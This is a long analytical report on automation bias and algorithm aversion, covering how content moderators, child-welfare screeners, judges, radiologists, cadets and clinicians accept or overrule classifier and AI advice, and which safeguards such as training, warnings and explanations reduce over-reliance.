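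The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database for each moderation action that affects a user. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. These statements can't show how often moderators defer to a classifier, because a platform doesn't file one when a moderator rejects a flag and leaves the post up. The statements also don't identify the posts, so outsiders can't judge the same cases.

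It isn't certain which decisions involved a person. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the data from all eight platforms. They also cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported a lot of fully automated moderation in their summary reports, but described the same kind of work as not fully automated in the database.

### A queue of 13,950 posts

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) break the rules. TikTok removed about that share of uploads worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. A classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 4,000 of the violations. If it also flags 1% of the 995,000 permitted posts, it adds 9,950 false alarms to the queue.

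In a hypothetical example, one reviewer accepts every flag, while another studies each post and catches 90% of the false flags. For simplicity, the second reviewer never clears a real violation.

| | Accepts every flag | Catches 90% of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 9,950 | 995 |
| Violations left up | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The careful reviewer keeps 8,955 permitted posts from being removed, but she never sees the 1,000 violations that the classifier missed. At 30 seconds a post, she needs about 116 hours to review the queue, while her colleague could finish much faster.

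Accepting every flag is a poor shortcut here, since only 29% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who rejected every flag without looking would be right 71% of the time, although she would leave all the violations up. If software first deletes the highest-scoring posts, violations make up an even smaller share of the queue. Suppose it deletes 3,000 violations and 100 permitted posts. The reviewer then receives 1,000 violations among 10,850 posts, or about 9%.

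Roughly 90% of the user reports in the Google queue that Thomas and colleagues studied were wrong. Moderators working through a queue like that may be more prone to alarm fatigue than to automation bias.

### Moderators and crowd workers with machine help

Thomas and colleagues ran two pilots in that queue. In the first, a large language model classified 2,700 reported posts without affecting what happened to them. The researchers estimated that the model could have dismissed 41.5% of the posts while still sending 95.1% of the violations to moderators. If a tenth of the posts broke the rules, the model would have dismissed about 1,120 posts, including about 13 correctly reported violations that no moderator would have reviewed.

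In the second pilot, moderators who had volunteered for the feature saw the model's keywords highlighted in posts. Over two weeks, their sensitivity rose by nine percentage points and their positive predictive value by 11, compared with the previous two weeks. They took about as long as before. If the highlights had only made them remove more posts, they would probably have caught more violations but also raised more false alarms, so the improvement in both measures suggests that they had become better at distinguishing violations from acceptable posts.

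However, the pilot had no comparison group, and each period covered only a little over 500 posts. The volunteers may have improved for some other reason, or the second batch may have been easier. The researchers also didn't report separate results for posts where the model highlighted the wrong words, so the pilot can't show whether the highlights caused automation bias. They do warn that this kind of help could bias moderators towards agreeing with the model.

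An experiment on a related task showed much more clearly that people adopted a model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to quotes from community discussions. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others did not.

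People labelling discussions about health in New York chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they worked without seeing the suggestions. Those who saw them chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Workers adopted the suggestions even when told they came from an AI. All five workers agreed on 8% of the suggested labels when they worked without the suggestions, and on up to 38% when the screen had them already highlighted. A manager who takes agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality could be misled by this increase, because all five people had seen the same suggestions.

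Saving effort doesn't explain this well. Workers with suggestions spent longer on each quote than those without, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. They did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task, and they were more confident in their answers. Some of the change may have been an improvement, since a person choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. But the theme "basing decisions on data" went from four of the 200 quotes to 19, which would change what a researcher concluded about why people got vaccinated.

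In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested giving people control over a classifier before it judged any posts. They asked 240 crowd workers to choose keywords. Most of the workers chose keywords to identify comments on which they trusted a classifier to detect abuse. The system would then report a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the classifier called it toxic. The other workers had no classifier, so the system would report every comment that contained one of their keywords.

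On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the classifier's training data, combining keywords with the classifier gave a higher positive predictive value than using either alone. The classifier was much less accurate on Reddit comments. There, the keywords still improved on the classifier, but combining the two did no better than using keywords alone.

The classifier also seems to have influenced which words workers picked. One common swear word was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but a poor one on Reddit, where people also use it in harmless comments. More than half of the workers who saw the classifier's output for Reddit chose that word, but it was not in the top ten among workers without the classifier.

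Real moderators were less willing to defer to the classifier. When Lai and colleagues let a version of it report comments on a Reddit forum, the forum's moderators asked them to turn it off because it raised too many false alarms.

Findings from crowd workers may not apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and all four that found none also used experts on familiar tasks. The survey suggests that people paid by the task have little reason to check a recommendation properly.

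Experiments in radiology show that experts doing familiar work can still be misled. Moderators, like crowd workers, also make many quick decisions about strangers. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. But moderators know the platform's policies and may have seen thousands of similar posts. Studies of crowd workers are therefore reasonable evidence that a suggested label can shift judgements of ambiguous text, but poor evidence of how much it shifts a professional's.

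### The father whose photographs Google flagged

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photographs so a doctor could look at them before a video appointment. The father, called Mark in The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), had taken pictures with his Android phone, which automatically backed them up to Google's servers.

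Mark's photographs were flagged by a Google classifier that could recognise abusive images of children that nobody had catalogued before. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator then checks whether a flagged image meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. Without the number and the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts.

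Mark asked for a review and explained the infection. Google refused a few days later without giving a reason. It had also reported him, as US law requires, and within a week of the photographs the San Francisco police had a search warrant for everything in his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't tell Mark because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He appealed to Google again with the police report, but that appeal also failed.

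At almost the same time, Google flagged photographs that a father in Houston had taken of his son at a paediatrician's request. The police cleared him as soon as he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either.

Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told The New York Times that the company's reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. She said Google had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical photographs. A later search of the account also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. The newspaper doesn't report whether the first reviewer saw a score, how long the review took or whether the reviewer knew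 about the doctor.

The first review may not have involved automation bias. The reporter saw the photographs and called the decision to flag them understandable, because they were explicit and only the context made them innocent. A reviewer who saw the same images without a flag might have made the same decision, especially since the alternative was to risk ignoring child abuse.

Lack of context can't explain the failed appeals as easily, because by then Google had Mark's explanation, and later the police report. The video may have counted against him, but the newspaper mentions nothing similar in the Houston case. Google said it stood by its decisions. Whoever handled the appeals may have been deferring to the software, to the first reviewer or to a company policy of not taking chances.

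The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, blamed both Google's software and its employees for the two cases. But human reviewers do sometimes reject such flags. EFF also describes 75 LinkedIn accounts whose files matched known abuse images in the second half of 2021. Manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 of the accounts, even though a match with a known image should be stronger evidence than a classifier's label on a new one.

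### When a moderator's decision trains the next classifier

Meta says it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology, so a wrong decision about one post can affect how later posts are classified. In the earlier example, the reviewer who accepts every flag would supply 13,950 examples of supposed violations, 71% of which were permitted posts. The careful reviewer would supply 4,995 examples, 20% of which were permitted posts. If the company also treated unflagged posts as examples of permitted content, the 1,000 missed violations would train the next classifier to miss similar posts.

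A reviewer who defers to the classifier accepts its errors. If it confuses a dialect with abuse, she confirms that mistake hundreds of times. Such errors do more damage than random ones, many of which would cancel out over a large set of examples.

Thomas and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect a language model. They did not retrain the model, but put five labelled comments in its instructions as examples before it judged each new one. When they reversed one of the five labels, the model's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.9% on hate speech and from 98.2% to 94.0% on election misinformation.

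The same loop can distort measured accuracy. If the company in the example checked its classifier against the reviewer who accepts everything, the classifier's positive predictive value would appear to be 100%. It would appear to be 36% if checked against the careful reviewer, while the true figure is 29%.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

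Deference could also inflate the accuracy figures that platforms publish. The European Commission requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. That is impressive if the people confirming them didn't know what the software had decided, but if they did, some of their agreement may have been deference. Even if the figure is accurate, an error rate of 2.4% across the roughly 98 million automated removals in the following six months would mean more than two million mistakes.

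Before Meta lets new AI systems make decisions, it plans to compare them with its most experienced reviewers. This is a sound test as long as those reviewers haven't seen the AI's answers and the posts include some that no classifier flagged.

### When people disagree about the right answer

No test can settle whether a post is hate speech the way a biopsy can settle whether a radiologist was right. Satire often repeats the insult or false claim that it mocks, so a moderator has to guess what the writer meant. The classifier in Lai's experiment wrongly labelled one Reddit comment toxic. Its writer, a Pakistani man, was complaining that a game had banned him for using a word that is widely considered a slur but that he had never found offensive.

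To check their data, Google's researchers reread 100 comments that moderators had judged acceptable. They agreed with the moderators on 77, thought eight broke the rules, and couldn't decide about 15 without more context. A comment urging someone to shoot a horse, for instance, could be a threat or a remark about a video game. The researchers' judgements weren't necessarily better than the moderators', since the researchers had no training in moderation and couldn't see the surrounding conversation, which the moderators could.

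They also looked at 400 comments on which the language model and the moderators disagreed. They sided with the moderators on 192 and with the model on 169, and couldn't decide on 39. For hate speech they sided with the model slightly more often. If a moderator had switched to the model's answer on one of these comments, it would be hard to say whether that was a negative consultation or a correction.

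The answer also depends on whose rules apply. Agence Europe reports that, according to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions. A moderator can correctly apply such a rule to a post that is legal and would be allowed on another platform.

Appeals don't provide a neutral standard either. According to the same report, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested over two years. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* found that independent dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole. A reversal may also mean only that a second reviewer read an ambiguous post differently.

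Researchers could measure deference without settling whether the moderator or the classifier is right. They could show a post to a large group of moderators, telling a random half that the classifier had labelled it hate speech and the other half that the classifier had labelled it permitted. If 70% of the first half and 40% of the second half removed the post, the label would have changed the removal rate by 30 percentage points. To judge whether moderators should have deferred that much, the researchers would need to choose a standard for the correct decision, such as the majority verdict of experienced moderators who had seen the whole conversation but no label.

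## How often do professionals overrule or ignore the machine?

Polish job centres used a profiling system to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks seldom changed the assigned category. Spanish police use the VioGén system to rate the risk that a domestic abuser will attack his victim again, and they have usually kept its ratings too. Low override rates like these may reflect automation bias, but they may also mean that the clerks and officers agreed with the system.

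American judges have been much less consistent. Many receive a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that people expected these scores to reduce incarceration sharply. Some studies found a much smaller reduction and others none, largely because judges differed so much in how often they followed the scores.

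A high override rate can reflect judges' own bias rather than corrections of the scores' mistakes. Alex Albright found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after judges began using scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

### When a fault made the scores wrong

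A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test of whether professionals notice a machine's mistakes. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20. A model calculated the score from government records about the family, and it reflected how likely the children were to be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

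The county later discovered that the model had been receiving wrong values for some records, often a zero instead of the correct value. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that most of the ones workers had seen were right or nearly right.

Workers investigated only 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, so in about a third of them they decided against the tool even though this required a supervisor's approval. When the label was wrong, they investigated 57%. (The 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher.)

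This is some evidence that workers could tell when a label was wrong, but the label may still have influenced them. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the label. The wrongly labelled cases should have had lower risk scores, yet workers investigated almost the same share of them. However, many of the errors were small, and a score shown as 18 instead of 17 is barely wrong.

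Workers did better when the score was too low. The table shows what happened to cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Score on the screen | Investigated | Accepted for services after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

A social worker visits each family under investigation and decides whether to open a case. The last column therefore suggests that the hotline workers had picked out families in real difficulty. But it leaves out the families whose reports the workers turned away, because nobody visited them.

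It is less clear how the workers did this. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. But after the county introduced the tool, the share of these cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. If the score itself had caused this rise, workers should have investigated fewer of the cases shown with a low score. Perhaps the tool's arrival made them read the records more carefully, or perhaps the caller's account was most alarming in the cases with the largest errors.

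The workers had two advantages that many professionals lack. They could open the records the model drew on and see the correct values, and they had learned the job without the model's scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started after the tool was introduced would do as well.

Scores that were too high made less difference to the workers' decisions, except in the highest band, where they investigated fewer of the overestimated cases. Judges in Maryland showed the opposite tendency when human errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. They were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, and tended to discount ones that were mistakenly harsh. Both groups may have looked hardest at recommendations that risked the outcome they most wanted to avoid, perhaps leaving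 a child in danger for hotline workers and an excessive sentence for judges.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that medical professionals can rely too little on AI. The chest X-ray readings described earlier come from their experiment with 227 radiologists. They recruited the radiologists through companies that supply remote readings and gave them an interface like their usual one. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible condition instead of a verdict. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard.

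The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They did become more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The radiologists moved their own probability estimates towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also improved their accuracy when they were unsure themselves and reduced it when they were confident.

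Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight will still make better diagnoses with it than without it. To do worse with the AI, she must also treat its prediction as independent of her own reading.

Suppose 5% of patients have fluid around a lung. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, decides it is probably harmless and puts the probability of fluid at 10%. The AI detects the same shadow and gives 40%. If she treated this as fully independent evidence, she would raise her estimate to 58%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own assessment, she would raise it to about 22%. But if the AI's figure reflects only what she has already considered, she should stay at 10%.

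In this example, her reluctance to trust the AI makes her error smaller. If her hospital told her to give the AI's output more weight without teaching her about the overlap, she would be further from the right answer.

The example also shows how these results fit with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions seemed to mislead even very experienced radiologists. If the radiologist should order another scan whenever the probability of fluid is at least 20%, the AI has led her to order an unnecessary one. A researcher would be right to record a commission error when counting errors on misleading cases, and also right to record automation neglect when estimating the average weight she gave the AI across all her cases.

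The two experiments also gave radiologists different kinds of advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single category, while Agarwal's saw probabilities that let them tell when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should diagnose each patient. They concluded that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This conclusion assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own information correctly, using both would be best for many more cases.

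People also under-weight AI advice outside radiology. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, describes the same tendency to hold on to a first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate.

### Aversion, appreciation and stereotypes

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In some of their experiments, people used admissions data to forecast how well MBA students would do. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they saw that it had beaten a human forecaster. Later research found that people would knowingly give up some accuracy for a little control over the algorithm's output.

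People may also be less forgiving of machines than of other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work by Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann, who found that people penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people in their experiments gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. It conflicts less with Dietvorst's finding than it seems to, because Dietvorst's participants became averse mainly after seeing the algorithm fail. But in one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

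Neither finding directly measures automation bias. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give both too little weight, or be wary of algorithms in general and still fail to check the one she is using. The medical reference service epocrates reports that algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. That figure doesn't show how strong the aversion was in each study or how much it reduced accuracy.

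De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may determine whether people show automation bias or aversion, a reasonable idea that doesn't fit the evidence well. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find, and aversion in forecasting, where any person or machine is bound to be wrong sometimes. But Agarwal's radiologists were making diagnoses and underused the AI, while the Spanish police were working with a forecast and seldom changed it.

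People may also follow the machine selectively, accepting its advice more readily when it matches a group stereotype about the person being assessed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. They found it in an experiment with members of the Dutch public, but it was no stronger for an algorithm's advice than for a human expert's. They didn't find it in a later experiment with civil servants. The Netherlands had just had a scandal over discriminatory checks on families who claimed childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal may have made the civil servants more careful. Neither the public nor the civil servants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

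The Kentucky judges' decisions look like selective adherence, since they were more likely to override a favourable score when the defendant was Black. But court records can't show whether the judges were influenced by a stereotype or by something else in the files.

### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. An armed force therefore has reason to worry about people rejecting correct output as well as accepting incorrect output.

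Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had earlier tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified version of the problem. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

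Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among those with the most background. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the experiment's questions about how AI works. Those rated as having the most background had mostly used AI or heard a lot about it, so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

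Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the five easier rounds, in which all the identifying features were visible.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 52% | 77% |
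| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that military education may help. But the first row suggests a simpler explanation, that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft and so had more reason to keep their own answers. The public scored 52%, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but each person had only five practice rounds, too few to measure skill well.

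The experimenters also made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was right only about half the time and the best policy was to ignore it. The cadets' reluctance to switch helped them here, but it would make them less accurate with a good system. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That was sensible given what they had been told, although the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. The public hardly responded to the description.

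The aversion figures seem too high. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, aversion in 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about 90% of its correct advice. The count probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. It therefore doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

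It is also hard to attribute the cadets' results to their knowledge of AI. They scored higher than the public on every measure of that knowledge, but people in the experiment with more background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The groups differed in other ways too. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022. The cadets answered three years later, when AI was much more familiar, and were training for a career in which they might have to make such decisions.

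### Whether people and AI do better together

If professionals always deferred to an AI, they would perform exactly as well with it as it does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) to compare results across tasks.

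On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. In most of the experiments, people chose between fixed options, and the losses came from these experiments. In tasks such as writing or making images, people with AI did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

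When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

Two tasks from one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show the difference. Some participants also saw a description of the AI's accuracy on that kind of case.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
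| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Anyone who accepted all the AI's answers about hotel reviews would have scored 73%. People scored 69%, so they must have rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. With the birds, they scored 90%, which is higher than they could have reached by always deferring to the AI or always ignoring it, so they must have been fairly good at choosing between its answers and their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

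This is strong evidence against the idea that people simply defer to AI, but it doesn't mean that they should generally defer more. The experiments varied enormously, and an average shortfall can't show whether people overruled the AI too often or just in the wrong cases. The losses are also measured against letting the AI decide alone. When the AI outperformed people, they did 0.74 standard deviations better with it than without it, a larger gain than usual.

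Inexperience with the particular AI may be part of the problem. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants found out whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the feedback may not have been the cause. Still, a doctor who works with one system for years and sees how her patients fare could do better than a participant who uses it for an hour.

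A newer review of 52 health care studies found a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which credits the review to Liu and colleagues, reports that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, gives figures that appear to come from the same review. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The article doesn't specify whether the seven points refer to sensitivity, overall accuracy or another measure.

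Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. This is compatible with the evidence that people defer more when they see an AI's answer early, because deferring to a good AI can raise average performance.

Medical Economics draws a harsher conclusion from the two reviews, that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. That is a fair reading of the comparison with AI alone, although an experiment that scores answers leaves out much of what a physician does. A hospital unwilling to let the AI decide alone must choose between clinicians with the AI and clinicians without it, and in both reviews that comparison favours using the AI.

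## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

A safeguard can reduce acceptance of wrong answers simply by making people less likely to accept any answer. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, and a warning cuts acceptance of its wrong answers from 60% to 40%, which prevents at most three errors. If acceptance of its right answers also falls, from 94% to 90%, people may lose three or four correct decisions and be no more accurate overall. This loss doesn't show up in a trial that measures only how people respond to the AI's wrong answers.

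### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes and that they should check it. Skitka tested several ways of doing this in her simulator experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Each student received one of three kinds of training.

| What the training said | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
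|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check every instruction | 3.31 (55%) |
| People make omission and commission errors with such aids, this is how to avoid them, and you must check every instruction | 2.59 (43%) |

Teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors by about a third, compared with the first kind of training. Showing half the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction had no significant effect. Nothing Skitka tried significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Students who receive no message have to keep watching all the gauges, because nothing indicates which one to check.

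Skitka concluded that teaching people about the errors worked better than ordering them to check, but her figures support this only weakly. If each kind of training went to 32 crews, then given how widely the scores varied, the gap of 1.25 errors between the first and third rows is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.72 between the second and third rows could well be. The experiment was also too small to dismiss the "Verify" prompt, because it could easily have missed a one-fifth reduction in commission errors. Skitka did not report whether the training made students reject more of the aid's correct instructions.

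Experiencing an aid's failures may reduce over-reliance more than a warning does. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey told everyone in an experiment that a fault-diagnosis aid could be wrong, but let only some of them encounter wrong diagnoses during practice. Those people later checked the aid more thoroughly, though still not completely. But people may also learn to expect too many failures. In a 2022 study by Nourani and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

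The studies in that review also found mixed results for warnings. People who selected job applicants using an AI dashboard checked its recommendations more closely if they knew it might make errors, and closer checking led to better decisions. But radiologists made much the same diagnoses whether they had read favourable or unfavourable information about their AI. A warning gives people a reason to check, which may be enough if the evidence is easy to interpret, but it doesn't make an ambiguous mammogram any clearer.

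Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than knowledge of AI. Dikmen and Burns found in 2022 that non-experts relied less on wrong predictions when they received facts about the subject. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. However, the training was not randomly assigned, so the people who chose it may already have been more careful or skilled.

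A randomised trial in Pakistan found that substantial over-reliance on AI can remain after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or conventional sources. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

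The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Both groups had sound recommendations for the other three cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the three cases where they appeared. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

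The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it measures the harm from errors in the advice, not the overall value of the advice.

### A second person and personal responsibility

Two people who each independently catch 60% of a machine's errors will together catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 40%, together they will catch 64%, hardly more than one attentive person. That may be why Skitka's pairs did no better than single students. Each pair also saw the same messages from the aid, so a wrong message could mislead both students.

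A second reviewer should help more if she decides without seeing the machine's output or her colleague's answer, but this takes about as much work as the first review. European guidelines recommend that two readers examine every screening mammogram, but a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). Two readings also aren't necessarily independent. In the standard arm of the MASAI trial, the double reading was "unblinded", meaning the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.

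Making people answer for their decisions can reduce over-reliance. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors if they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A general reminder of responsibility seems to be less effective. In the study of job applicants, stressing people's responsibility did not significantly change how closely they checked the AI.

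Accountability can also increase over-reliance when following the machine is easier to defend than overruling it, as it is for a loan officer judged on defaults. To encourage her to check the score, her manager would have to ask about decisions that followed it as well as those that overruled it.

### Explanations

Explanations have mostly failed to help people catch an AI's mistakes, though many designers hope that bad reasons will reveal a wrong answer. In the law school admission experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models and found that highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction did not protect the clinicians from the bias.

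Several of the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed found problems with using explanations as a safeguard. Heatmaps on mammograms helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. One study found that complex explanations were too demanding for people to process well, while another found that very simple ones made people especially vulnerable to wrong advice. Offering several types of explanation did not significantly help people detect errors.

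Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make people more willing to accept a system but often don't improve their decisions. They propose explanations that encourage people to check the evidence for themselves. Their review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations, so it may have missed designs that worked.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why results vary. They argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. In their experiments with mazes, an explanation that made the AI's answer easy to verify reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve.

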